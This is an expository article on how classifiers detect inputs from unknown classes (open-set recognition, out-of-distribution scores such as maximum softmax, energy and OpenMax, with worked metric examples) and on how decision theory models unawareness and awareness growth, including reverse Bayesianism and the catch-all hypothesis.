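# Open-set recognition and novelty detection: how machines notice possibilities they were not built to consider

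## Classifiers with a fixed list of answers

Open-set recognition is the machine learning task of sorting inputs into known categories while rejecting those that belong to none. Like the related tasks of novelty detection and out-of-distribution detection, it deals with a limitation of the ordinary classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each new input to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier trained only to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, for example, must label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may even do so with high confidence if the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs.

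Such a program is a closed-set classifier. It relies on the closed-set assumption that training data and later inputs come from the same classes and the same kind of data (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018, *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*). This assumption holds well enough in laboratory tests but fails in driving or medical diagnosis, where an unseen class, one with no training examples, can turn up at any time. The practical question is therefore how reliably a learned system can tell that an input belongs to none of the classes it knows.

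### How softmax shares out the probability

A neural network classifier usually works in two steps. It first computes a score, called a logit, for each class on its list. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With a cat score *c* and a dog score *d*:

P(cat) = exp(*c*) / (exp(*c*) + exp(*d*))

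Scores of 4 for cat and 1 for dog give probabilities of about 95% for cat and 5% for dog. The two probabilities add up to 100% whatever the picture shows, so none is left for an airplane. Because the classifier has no output for "airplane", it cannot rate that answer even as unlikely. Decision theorists similarly distinguish between considering a possibility improbable and having no representation of it, which they call unawareness.

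The division also discards information. Softmax depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of −4 and −7 produce the same 95% and 5%. A picture that matches both classes badly can therefore get the same probabilities as a clear picture of a cat.

Training does little to fix this, because it adjusts the network only to separate the listed classes from one another. A network that learns to tell trucks from cars won't necessarily learn what distinguishes both from a dog. Li and colleagues conclude that using such networks to detect unfamiliar inputs is fundamentally misconceived. Their argument establishes only that training doesn't guarantee successful detection, and they grant that methods of this kind sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests.

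*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of classifiers becomes highly confident on inputs far from the training data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative values into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line leading away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the class scores change at different constant rates, so the gap between the top score and the rest grows without limit, and softmax pushes the probability of the leading class towards one. The result holds for almost every direction, given a mild condition on the network's weights.

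The result does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older design, the radial basis function network, approaches equal probabilities for all classes far from its training examples, so extreme confidence there is a fault of particular designs. But even this network can only give cat and dog equal probabilities for an unfamiliar input, and it might do the same for a photograph of a small furry animal in bad light.

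### Declining to answer

Engineers have long allowed classifiers to refuse to answer, and Chow gave the classic rule for this reject option in 1970. Suppose that the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for a refusal, and that the most probable class has probability *p*. Answering then has an expected penalty of 10 × (1 − *p*), which is no greater than the penalty for refusing only when *p* is at least 0.9. In general, the cutoff is one minus the penalty for a refusal divided by the penalty for an error. *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) explains that Chow called the rule optimal in the sense that it refuses as few inputs as possible for any given error rate.

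With a cutoff of 0.9, the cat-dog classifier declines to label an animal that it rates 60% cat and 40% dog, but it labels the airplane a cat because it rates it 95% cat. The rule is working as intended. Chow assumed that the designer knows every class and all the relevant probabilities, so the only reason to refuse is doubt between listed classes. Dalitz makes the same point about any reject option that relies on estimated class probabilities, which must sum to one and so leave no room for a class outside the list.

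In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson renamed Chow's refusal an "ambiguity reject" and added a "distance reject" for inputs so far from the training examples that they probably belong to none of the training classes. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues keep this division, calling the two types ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, and trace them to different causes. Ambiguity arises where classes overlap in the chosen features, or where the model is too simple for the true boundary, as when the model can only draw a straight line and the boundary is curved. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. Novelty arises because no training set contains every situation, or because a sensor breaks, the world changes, or an adversary builds an input to mislead the system.

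An input can be novel in this sense without belonging to a new class. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, cite a medical model that withholds predictions for patients younger than any in its training data. Its list of diagnoses may be complete, but the model lacks evidence about children.

In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult and colleagues (2019) deny that a single measure of doubt covers both cases. They write that "uncertain is not unknown", and add that unknown inputs need not look uncertain to a learning system. The classifier's output shows uncertainty about the ambiguous animal, even though the animal is familiar, and none about the unfamiliar airplane.

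Boult and colleagues also reject a second old remedy, which is to add a background or "garbage" class to the list. The cat-dog classifier would then have a third answer, "anything else", so softmax would no longer have to divide all the probability between cat and dog. But the new class needs training examples, and nobody can collect a representative sample of everything that is neither a cat nor a dog. Li and colleagues tried a small version by training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". When tested on other classes, the network correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the listed classes. An extra class helps only when the designer can roughly foresee what else will turn up.

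### Several names for neighbouring tasks

Separate research communities studied unfamiliar inputs and developed overlapping terms. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to organize five of these terms. In their scheme, "in-distribution" inputs come from the source that supplied the training data, and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) inputs come from a different one.

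| Task | What it should pick out | Does it also sort the familiar inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Departures from a predefined "normal", in content or in appearance, such as a factory defect | No |
| Novelty detection | Inputs that fit no training category, often kept as material for further learning | No |
| Open-set recognition | Inputs from unseen classes | Yes |
| OOD detection | Inputs from a different source than the training data, in practice mostly unseen classes | Usually |
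| Outlier detection | Members of a given collection that differ markedly from the rest | No |

For classifiers, open-set recognition and OOD detection are nearly the same task. Yang and colleagues find that they differ mostly in research habits. Open-set researchers usually take one dataset and hold back some of its classes, for example training on six of the ten handwritten digits and testing on all ten. OOD researchers train on one dataset and use others as the source of unfamiliar examples. They also use extra training examples more freely, which open-set researchers discourage because they want a provable limit on risk.

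Other surveys define these terms differently. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats novelty detection as open-set recognition with a single known class, whereas Yang and colleagues allow any number of known classes. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some studies use the terms interchangeably, but it distinguishes between them. For a horse detector, it counts a zebra as an anomaly and a new breed of horse as a novelty. Under the definition in the table, the new breed would not be novel because it still belongs to the training category, horses. Readers comparing results across papers therefore have to check what each paper set out to detect.

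By holding back some classes from training, an experimenter can measure how incomplete a classifier's list is. Geng and colleagues define the "openness" of a test as 1 − √(2*T* / (*T* + *U*)), where *T* is the number of classes in training and *U* the number in testing. A test with no new classes has an openness of zero, and the digit experiment, with *T* = 6 and *U* = 10, has an openness of about 0.13. Calculating openness requires a value for *U*, which nobody has in ordinary use.

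### What has changed about the input

An input can differ from the training data in two ways, and a detector that confuses them will flag the wrong inputs. Semantic shift introduces new classes. Covariate shift keeps the same classes but changes how their members look, as when a dog is drawn instead of photographed or a scan comes from a different hospital's machine. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an input can show either or both. A classifier trained without bicycles should flag a bicycle as an unknown concept. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of tests for image classifiers, counts a blurry dog as in-distribution because it is still a dog.

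Most designers want a classifier to cope with covariate shift and to report semantic shift. Yang and colleagues mention medical imaging as an exception, where a cautious designer may want the system to refuse any scan that departs from the training data, whatever the scan shows.

Researchers further divide unfamiliar inputs into near OOD, which closely resemble the training data, and far OOD, which plainly differ from it. For a classifier of everyday objects and animals, other everyday objects are near, while handwritten digits and surface textures are far. The dividing line varies between benchmarks. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of one benchmark, defined near inputs as differing from the training data only in meaning, and far inputs as also differing obviously in style. Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to divide datasets by meaning for ImageNet, a photograph collection whose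 standard version has 1,000 diverse classes, so they grouped the unfamiliar datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. The near datasets in that benchmark are by definition the ones those detectors handled worse, so lower scores on them are expected.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces the single cutoff between near and far with eight levels of distance in meaning and eight in appearance, which sort a larger ImageNet collection into 64 groups. It measures each distance from the test image to the nearest training image. This approach is probably more accurate, since no natural boundary separates near from far.

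### Measuring a detector

Nearly all the methods end by computing a novelty score for each input and flagging the input as novel if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A lower probability indicates a more unfamiliar input.

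Researchers mostly report results using two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses this definition of FPR@95.

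Suppose a detector gives twenty photographs of cats and dogs the novelty scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and gives five photographs of other things the scores 5.5, 15.5, 18.5, 24 and 30. There are 100 ways to pair a foreign photograph with a familiar one. The foreign photograph has the higher score in 5 + 15 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 78 of them, so the AUROC is 0.78. To accept 95% of the cats and dogs, the detector must accept nineteen of the twenty, which puts the threshold just above 19. Three of the five foreign photographs score below that and are accepted too, so the FPR@95 is 60%. A detector can therefore have a respectable-looking AUROC and still miss most foreign photographs.

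FPR@95 can mislead because some papers reverse it, reporting the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example, the detector must catch all five unfamiliar inputs to reach 95%, so the threshold sits just below 5.5 and the detector wrongly flags fifteen of the twenty cats and dogs, or 75%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found studies that refer to one another but switch between the two versions without explanation.

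Li and colleagues used these measures to check how well a model's uncertainty identifies images from unknown classes. They tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet with four scores derived from the logits, including the largest softmax probability. The average FPR@95 was above 60%, so most of the foreign images were accepted as familiar. On pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, the scores did about as well as guessing, because the model they examined was as sure of its answers there as on ordinary photographs. Other errors were familiar images flagged as unknown. These were ImageNet photographs that contain several listed objects and so have more than one right answer, and the models were much less certain about them than about other familiar images. The AUROC fell to about 0.6 when these photographs were compared with images from unseen classes.

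## Unawareness and awareness of unawareness in decision theory

An incomplete list of possibilities is also a problem for theories of rational choice. In the standard theory, a person assigns a probability to every state the world might be in, and learning rules out some states but cannot add any. Yet people sometimes start to consider things that had never crossed their minds. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a man who has a house built and never considers that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants.

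### Why unawareness differs from probability zero

If the man had thought of the regulation and given it a probability of zero, he would pay nothing for a bet that the city will forbid the driveway, and he would be certain of winning a bet that it won't. If he has never thought of the regulation, he has no view of either bet.

*Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) defines this difference in terms of choices. An event is "null" for a person if changing what an option pays in that event never changes how the person ranks the option. For someone certain that the city will allow the driveway, a ban is null but permission is not. For someone unaware of the issue, both are null. Suppose the contract for the house has one clause that pays the buyer £1,000 if the city forbids the driveway and another that pays £1,000 if it doesn't. Neither clause affects the unaware buyer's offer until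 he reads the small print, but reading it would also end his unawareness, so the definition is hard to apply as a test.

### The impossibility result of 1998

Dekel and colleagues asked whether the usual model of knowledge can describe such a man. The model has a set of states, Ω, and it represents an event as the set of states in which that event happens. K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows that E has happened, U(E) is the set in which he is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not". They impose three axioms on unawareness:

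- *Plausibility*: someone unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that he doesn't know it.
- *KU introspection*: nobody knows that he is unaware of a particular event E.
- *AU introspection*: someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

The usual model also assumes necessitation, which means that in every state the person knows anything that is true in all states (Ω).

Suppose that in some state the man is unaware of the regulation, E. By AU introspection, he is also unaware of the event U(E). Plausibility applies to that event too, so he does not know that he doesn't know U(E). But KU introspection makes "he doesn't know U(E)" true in every state, so in this model it is the same event as Ω. The man therefore fails to know Ω, and this is where the axioms collide with necessitation. In symbols:

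U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

No state is left in which he is unaware of anything.

Giving up necessitation alone does not fix the model. Suppose we replace it with monotonicity, another common assumption, which holds that a person who knows something also knows whatever follows from it. Then anyone who is unaware of one thing knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also tried a much weaker requirement, that someone aware of a claim knows trivial truths about it, such as "if the city forbids the driveway, then it forbids the driveway". Under this requirement, a person unaware of one event is unaware of every event and again knows nothing.

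Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two features of the model. Every claim is either true or false in every state, and whether a person knows a claim depends only on the set of states in which it is true. The same states must therefore serve as both the analyst's description of the world and the man's, although his should leave out the regulation. Dekel and colleagues sketch a remedy that adds "subjective" states, in which claims about the regulation are neither true nor false. Schipper uses a family of state spaces with richer and poorer vocabularies, and an unaware person reasons in one of the poorer ones.

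Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the proof needs the three axioms to hold in every state, including states included in the model only to describe what the person considers possible. They construct a three-state model in which the axioms hold in the state that represents the actual situation, necessitation holds throughout, and the person is still unaware of something. The theorems in the 1998 paper therefore do not fully prove the claim in its title, *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*.

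But Fritz and Lederman also prove an impossibility result whose assumptions need to hold only in the state that represents the actual situation. It assumes that anyone aware of "not *p*" is aware of *p*, and that anyone aware of "*p* and *q*" is aware of each part. In a standard model, any event E is the same as "E and Ω", where Ω is the event that contains every state, so a person aware of E is aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of the impossible event, so the person is aware of the impossible event too. The impossible event is the same as "the impossible event and F" for any event F, so the person is aware of every event. Whether a standard model can work then depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. They argue that standard models may suit two of these notions, because someone can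 be aware of a conjunction in those senses without being aware of its parts.

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, offers a different defense of standard models. He argues that a person with real unawareness violates necessitation anyway, so it cannot count against the model, and he proposes a revised version.

### Believing that something is missing

Under KU introspection, the man cannot know that he is unaware of the driveway regulation. He can still hold the vaguer belief that there is something he hasn't thought of, a belief Dekel and colleagues regard as quite plausible. To express it, logicians needed a language that could refer to a missing claim without stating it.

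Fagin and Halpern took the first step in 1988 by attaching awareness to sentences instead of events. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) builds on their definition of explicit knowledge, in which a person explicitly knows a sentence if he is aware of it and it is true in every state he considers possible. In the version the paper uses, a person is aware of a sentence if he is aware of all the basic claims in it. "The city forbids the driveway or it doesn't" and "it will rain or it won't" are true in the same states, but the man can explicitly know the second without explicitly knowing the first. The 1998 proof does not apply here because it treats two sentences as one event if they are true in the same states.

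Halpern and Rêgo later added quantifiers, the logical symbols for "all" and "some". With X for explicit knowledge and A for awareness, the belief that something is missing becomes:

X(∃*x* ¬A(*x*))

The formula means that the person knows there is some sentence *x* of which he is unaware. He can know this without being able to give an example. He may also be unsure whether he has missed anything. The logic allows for this uncertainty by letting the vocabulary differ between states. Some states he considers possible contain only claims he understands, while others contain extra claims, which Halpern and Piermont call "shadow propositions". These are placeholders for whatever he has failed to think of. When he hears of the regulation, he can match it to a placeholder, though he may be uncertain which one it fits.

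### Reverse Bayesianism

These logics describe what a person is aware of at a given time. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) addresses how their probabilities should change when they think of something new. It proposes that the old possibilities should lose some probability to the new one, while the ratios between the old ones' probabilities stay the same.

Suppose someone hears an animal in the garden at night and thinks it is a cat with probability 0.6 or a dog with probability 0.4. It then occurs to her that it could be a fox, and she gives that a probability of 0.1. She divides the remaining 0.9 between cat and dog in the old ratio of 3 to 2, so cat falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and dog to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If she later rules out the fox, ordinary Bayesian updating takes her back to 0.6 and 0.4, which is why this rule is called reverse Bayesianism.

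Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The main one is that a discovery should not change how a person ranks two options that differ only in what they pay in the old states. Suppose the woman in the garden cares only about expected winnings and is at first indifferent between a bet that pays £2 if the animal is a cat and one that pays £3 if it is a dog, since both are worth £1.20 on average. Neither bet pays anything for a fox, so she should still be indifferent after thinking of foxes. Both bets are now worth £1.08, and they can have equal value only if a cat is still 1.5 times as probable as a dog.

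In the full theory, a state specifies what each available option would lead to. Two options with two possible outcomes give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to 3² = 9, including the original four. Discovering a third option instead raises it to 2³ = 8 by splitting each old state in two. The rule then preserves the ratios between the old states' probabilities, where each old state's probability is now the total for its two parts.

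The same rule covers possibilities that someone had represented but ruled out. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls became breeding grounds for the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. Karni and Vierø treat this as the discovery of a new link between a known action and a known outcome. Ordinary updating cannot raise a probability of zero, so such a discovery needs a special rule even though it adds nothing to the list. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the theory to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

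Karni and Vierø's theory does not determine how probable the fox should be. They answer that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine a person's starting probabilities either. This is fair, but an ordinary Bayesian needs them only once, whereas their decision maker needs a new starting point at every discovery.

Critics also doubt that the ratios should always stay the same. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, recounts a counterexample by Anna Mahtani. You are staying with Bob, a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both have probability one half. Then you realize that there may be another tenant. If those two claims must keep their ratio of one to one, the other tenant must have probability zero. This refutes a broad form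 of the rule that covers every basic claim, but Karni and Vierø's own theorem compares states that exclude each other. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of the broad principle gives the right results.

Pettigrew also offers an example against the narrower form. Someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics assigns a probability of one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. On learning that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, this person might reasonably assign one quarter to each of the four positions, which makes "liberal" twice as probable as "conservative". The example will not persuade anyone who thinks that probabilities shouldn't depend on how finely someone divides the options.

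Halpern and Piermont point out that a discovery can itself be evidence, which is probably a more serious difficulty. Someone who believes he fully understands a situation may judge a colleague's odd behaviour irrational. If he then finds that he had overlooked something, he has reason to think the colleague had good grounds, even before he works out what the new fact implies. A defender of the rule can reply that this person has learned something as well as become aware of it, and that the rule covers only the change in awareness. But the two often happen together, and then the rule alone does not determine what he should believe.

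### Putting a value on the unknown

A person who follows reverse Bayesianism in its original form always acts as if her current list of possible outcomes were complete, no matter how often it has proved incomplete. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, remove this oddity by adding an outcome, written *x*, that means "none of the above". It may stand for one unknown outcome, many, or none.

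Karni and Vierø illustrate awareness of unawareness with two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail or have some effect *x* that nobody has imagined. A state specifies the outcome of both medicines, so there are 3² = 9 states, and only the four without *x* can be fully described. The decision maker has a probability for each state and a single utility for *x*, which reflects whether she regards the unknown with fear or excitement. Karni and Vierø infer that utility from her choices, so they allow only bets that someone could settle. A bet can therefore promise "whatever new outcome turns up" only in states where one does turn up.

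Suppose that success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. An old medicine succeeds 70% of the time and fails the other 30%. A new one succeeds 75% of the time, fails 20% of the time and leads to some unforeseen outcome, *x*, the remaining 5% of the time. Its expected utility is 0.75 plus 0.05 times the utility of *x*, so it beats the old medicine's 0.70 as long as the utility of *x* is above −1. The patient should reject the new medicine only if she expects the gap between failure and the unforeseen outcome to be larger than the gap between success and failure.

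When a decision maker discovers a new outcome, she can describe part of what she had grouped under "none of the above". The probabilities of the states she could already describe keep their ratios. Her sense of how much remains unknown may shrink, grow or stay the same, and the model does not predict which. For example, mapping a new region left explorers with less of the Earth to discover, whereas finding the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had been able to ask before. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) studies beliefs about how often novelties will appear and shows that several well-known rules for predicting them satisfy reverse Bayesianism.

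Assigning a single utility to everything unknown is a strong simplification. In *Lost in objective translation*, Vierø (2022) imagines someone offered two COVID-19 vaccines with different names but identical scientific descriptions. This person expects any surprise from the first to be good and any surprise from the second to be bad, and so prefers the first vaccine to none, but prefers none to the second. An observer who records both simply as "vaccine" would conclude that the person prefers vaccination to no vaccination and also the reverse. The choices are consistent and only seem contradictory because the observer has merged two attitudes toward the unknown.

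Vierø therefore lets the utility of the unknown vary with the option chosen and with the state. She also gives a test for whether describing a person's choices requires such a model. The test compares two options whose outcomes are known and identical in every state but one, where both lead to something unknown. If the person strictly prefers one of them, he must expect different kinds of surprise from them. The test cannot show how many kinds he has in mind. The added freedom also makes the model less predictive, since a preference between two options with unknown effects may reflect only a different feeling about each.

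### The dispute over the catch-all

Philosophers have a similar device for hypotheses called the catch-all, which is the proposition that none of the listed hypotheses is true. One reason to include it is that a person who divides all her probability among an incomplete list will accept bad bets. In Pettigrew's example, she gives one third each to Jan being liberal, centrist or conservative, so she will pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3 if the corresponding label is correct. She breaks even at best, and loses £3 if Jan turns out to be a leftist.

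The philosophers of science Abner Shimony, Wesley Salmon and John Earman objected that evidence has no definite likelihood under the catch-all. Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. For the catch-all, that probability is an average over all the unformulated hypotheses, weighted by how probable each one is, and nobody can calculate it.

The animal in the garden shows how much depends on the missing number. Let the probabilities be 0.54 for a cat, 0.36 for a dog and 0.10 for anything else, and suppose that the woman notices a musky smell. She would expect the smell with probability 0.1 from a cat and 0.2 from a dog. If *L* is its probability given "anything else", the catch-all now has the probability:

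0.10*L* / (0.054 + 0.072 + 0.10*L*)

This is zero if *L* is zero and about 44% if *L* is one. She therefore cannot determine from the evidence alone how strongly to believe that the animal is neither a cat nor a dog. She can still compare the listed animals, because a dog is now 0.072/0.054, or about 1.3, times as probable as a cat whatever *L* is. The objection is strongest against anyone who wants an absolute probability that the list is incomplete.

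A Bayesian who treats probabilities as personal opinions can reply that *L* is an opinion like any other, and that the woman may have a rough view of how often strange animals smell. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that defective catch-alls do not provide a successful case against orthodox Bayesianism. In her alternative, the refinement view, awareness grows when a person becomes able to draw finer distinctions. On this view, the woman who thinks of foxes has divided "neither cat nor dog" into "fox" and "none of the three", rather than added a possibility from outside her list. She might split the original probability of 0.10 into 0.07 for "fox" and 0.03 for "none of the three".

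This lets her keep using ordinary probability theory, in which the probabilities of the parts of a possibility must add up to the probability of the whole. But that rule doesn't determine how she should split the 0.10, or whether the total should still be 0.10 after she has thought of foxes.

### Arguments that stop agreeing

Pettigrew examined whether the standard case for Bayesian updating could fill this gap. He took six arguments that people should update on new evidence by conditioning their earlier probabilities on it. Three are based on practical payoffs and three on the accuracy of beliefs. But the six arguments lead to conflicting answers when awareness grows.

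According to two of the arguments, a person should choose the plan for changing her beliefs that has the highest expected value by her present probabilities. She cannot calculate that value for a discovery she hasn't made, because the possibilities she now considers do not specify what she might come to think of. She cannot even deliberately plan for a particular discovery, since considering it would make her aware of it. These arguments therefore do not limit the probabilities she adopts after a discovery.

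Another two require her present probabilities to be a weighted average of those she might adopt later. This permits some strange plans. Someone who thinks Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right could plan to raise the probability of "right" to 7/12 if she learns of a distinction within the left, and to raise that of "left" to 7/12 if she learns of one within the right. The two shifts cancel out on average, but neither has any evident justification.

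Under the remaining two arguments, she should adopt whichever new probabilities her old ones rate best. If she has only subdivided an old possibility, she must keep her old probabilities, which would rule out the even division among four political positions. If the new possibility lies outside her list, her old probabilities no longer cover all the cases, and the arguments don't constrain her new ones. On the refinement view, a catch-all would make such a discovery a subdivision, so she would again have to keep her old probabilities.

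Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains people much less when their awareness grows than when they receive evidence. He argues that a person's old probabilities guide her only as long as she still sees the world through them, and that an unforeseen possibility can make her set them aside and choose new ones. New evidence does this less often, because people have usually considered in advance that they might receive it. She may also replace only some of her probabilities. The woman in the garden, for example, might rethink which animals visit at night without revising her opinion of Jan's politics.

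## How a detector scores an input as unfamiliar

Unlike a person, a closed-set classifier can't reserve some probability for "none of the above", so a detector has to infer unfamiliarity from something else, such as the class scores, the network's internal features or a separate model of the training data. Each of these yields a number that measures something slightly different from what the designer wants to know, which is whether the input belongs to any known class.

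### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave the problem its first formal definition in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They worked with support vector machines, which in their simplest form separate two classes with a flat boundary. In their illustration, a raccoon falls on the dog side of a boundary that separates dogs from frogs and birds. It is classified as a dog because everything on that side is, however far it lies from any dog in the training data.

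Scheirer and colleagues use "open space" for the regions far from any training example. Open space risk is the share of the accepted space that is open:

R_O(*f*) = ∫_O *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫_S *f*(*x*) d*x*

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 where the classifier accepts an input as a known class and 0 elsewhere, and O is the accepted open space. S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples and keeps the volumes finite.

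Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement, and anything between 2 and 6 counts as near the dogs in the training data. If it accepts every value from 2 up to an outer limit of 20, 14 of the 18 units it accepts are open, so the risk is 14/18, or 0.78. Adding a second boundary at 7 leaves 5 accepted units, 1 of them open, and the risk falls to 0.2. Scheirer and colleagues used this idea to build the 1-vs-set machine, a classifier that accepts only the slab between two parallel planes. With more than one measurement, though, the slab still extends without limit in the other directions.

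A classifier could also lower the risk R_O(*f*) by accepting so narrow a region that it rejected many real dogs. The full definition of open-set recognition is therefore to minimize R_O(*f*) + λR_E(*f*), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets the balance.

Open space risk describes a classifier as a whole and doesn't score individual inputs. It also isn't the probability of a mistake, because unseen classes may all lie close to the dogs, with none in the distant regions. Its value can also depend on where the outer limit is set. Moving the limit from 20 to 100 raises the risk of the same one-boundary classifier from 0.78 to 0.96.

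### OpenMax

The definition does not specify how to measure distance, or in what space. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) measured it in the space of a neural network's class scores. They observed that a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and large fish, but not for baseballs. A picture of something else may get a high score for "hammerhead" without matching the rest of this pattern.

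Their method, OpenMax, replaces softmax in a network that has already finished training:

1. For each class, average the score vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.
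3. For a new image, measure the distance to the averages of the few top-scoring classes. Each class's curve converts the distance into a probability *w* that the image is an outlier for that class.
4. Reduce each of those scores in proportion to its *w*, with smaller reductions for lower-ranked classes, and give the total amount removed to a new "unknown" class.
5. Apply softmax to the longer list. Reject the image if "unknown" comes top, or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

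The airplane in the earlier example scored 4 for cat and 1 for dog. If its *w* for cat is 0.9, and we move that full proportion of the cat score to "unknown" and leave the dog score unchanged, cat falls to 0.4 and "unknown" receives 3.6. Softmax then gives about 90% to "unknown", where it previously gave 95% to cat. For a typical cat photograph with the same scores and a *w* of 0.05, cat keeps about 92%.

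The 90% is OpenMax's measure of how extreme the pattern of scores is for the network's top-scoring classes, not an estimate of how often such images turn out to be foreign. It depends on settings such as the number of distances in the fit and the number of classes to revise, which Bendale and Boult tuned using sample images from outside the known classes. An unlisted species of shark may produce nearly the usual shark pattern, so they also kept the threshold on the winning probability.

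### Scores computed from the logits

The maximum softmax probability, the baseline score from 2016, needs no fitting. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* warns against reading this number as confidence. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Real digits usually scored even higher, so a high enough threshold could separate much of the noise from them. The score measures how far the top class is ahead of the others, so it can help only when unfamiliar inputs produce a smaller lead than familiar ones.

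The energy score also uses the overall level of the scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its simplest form and with *z*ₖ for the score of class *k*, as:

E(*x*) = −log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

A familiar input should have low energy, which means a high value of the log-sum-exp that follows the minus sign. Suppose that a network with three classes scores a photograph of a cat and a photograph of an airplane as follows:

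| Photograph | Scores for cat, dog and horse | Maximum softmax probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (6, 1, 0) | 0.991 | 6.01 |
| Airplane | (2, −3, −4) | 0.991 | 2.01 |

For the cat, the exponentials of the scores are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1. The highest softmax probability is 403.4 divided by this total, or 0.991, and the log-sum-exp is the logarithm of the total, or 6.01. Each airplane score is exactly 4 lower, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the log-sum-exp to 2.01. A detector that flags inputs with a log-sum-exp below 5 would therefore flag only the airplane, whereas no threshold on the softmax probability could separate the two pictures.

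The logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the largest score minus the log-sum-exp of all the scores. Both quantities tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the useful signal. Liu and colleagues show a real pair like the one in the table. A network trained on photographs of everyday objects and animals gave a top probability of 1.0 to a photograph of that kind and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, while the log-sum-exps were 11.19 and 7.11, respectively.

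They argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the score of the correct class, which dominates the sum. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so both rows of the table would incur the same loss if "cat" were the right answer for each. Training therefore doesn't directly reward a high overall level of scores, and the difference that the energy score relies on is a by-product. The energy score measures how strongly the input activates the known classes together, and an object from an unknown class can also activate them strongly if it shares enough of their features.

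An even simpler score is the largest logit, here 6 and 2. With three classes, it differs from the log-sum-exp by at most log 3, or about 1.1.

Researchers still use these older scores as baselines. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) tested the maximum softmax probability, the largest logit and OpenMax alongside two newer methods. The 1-vs-set machine is mainly of historical interest, and Bendale and Boult had already found in 2016 that it performed much worse than OpenMax.

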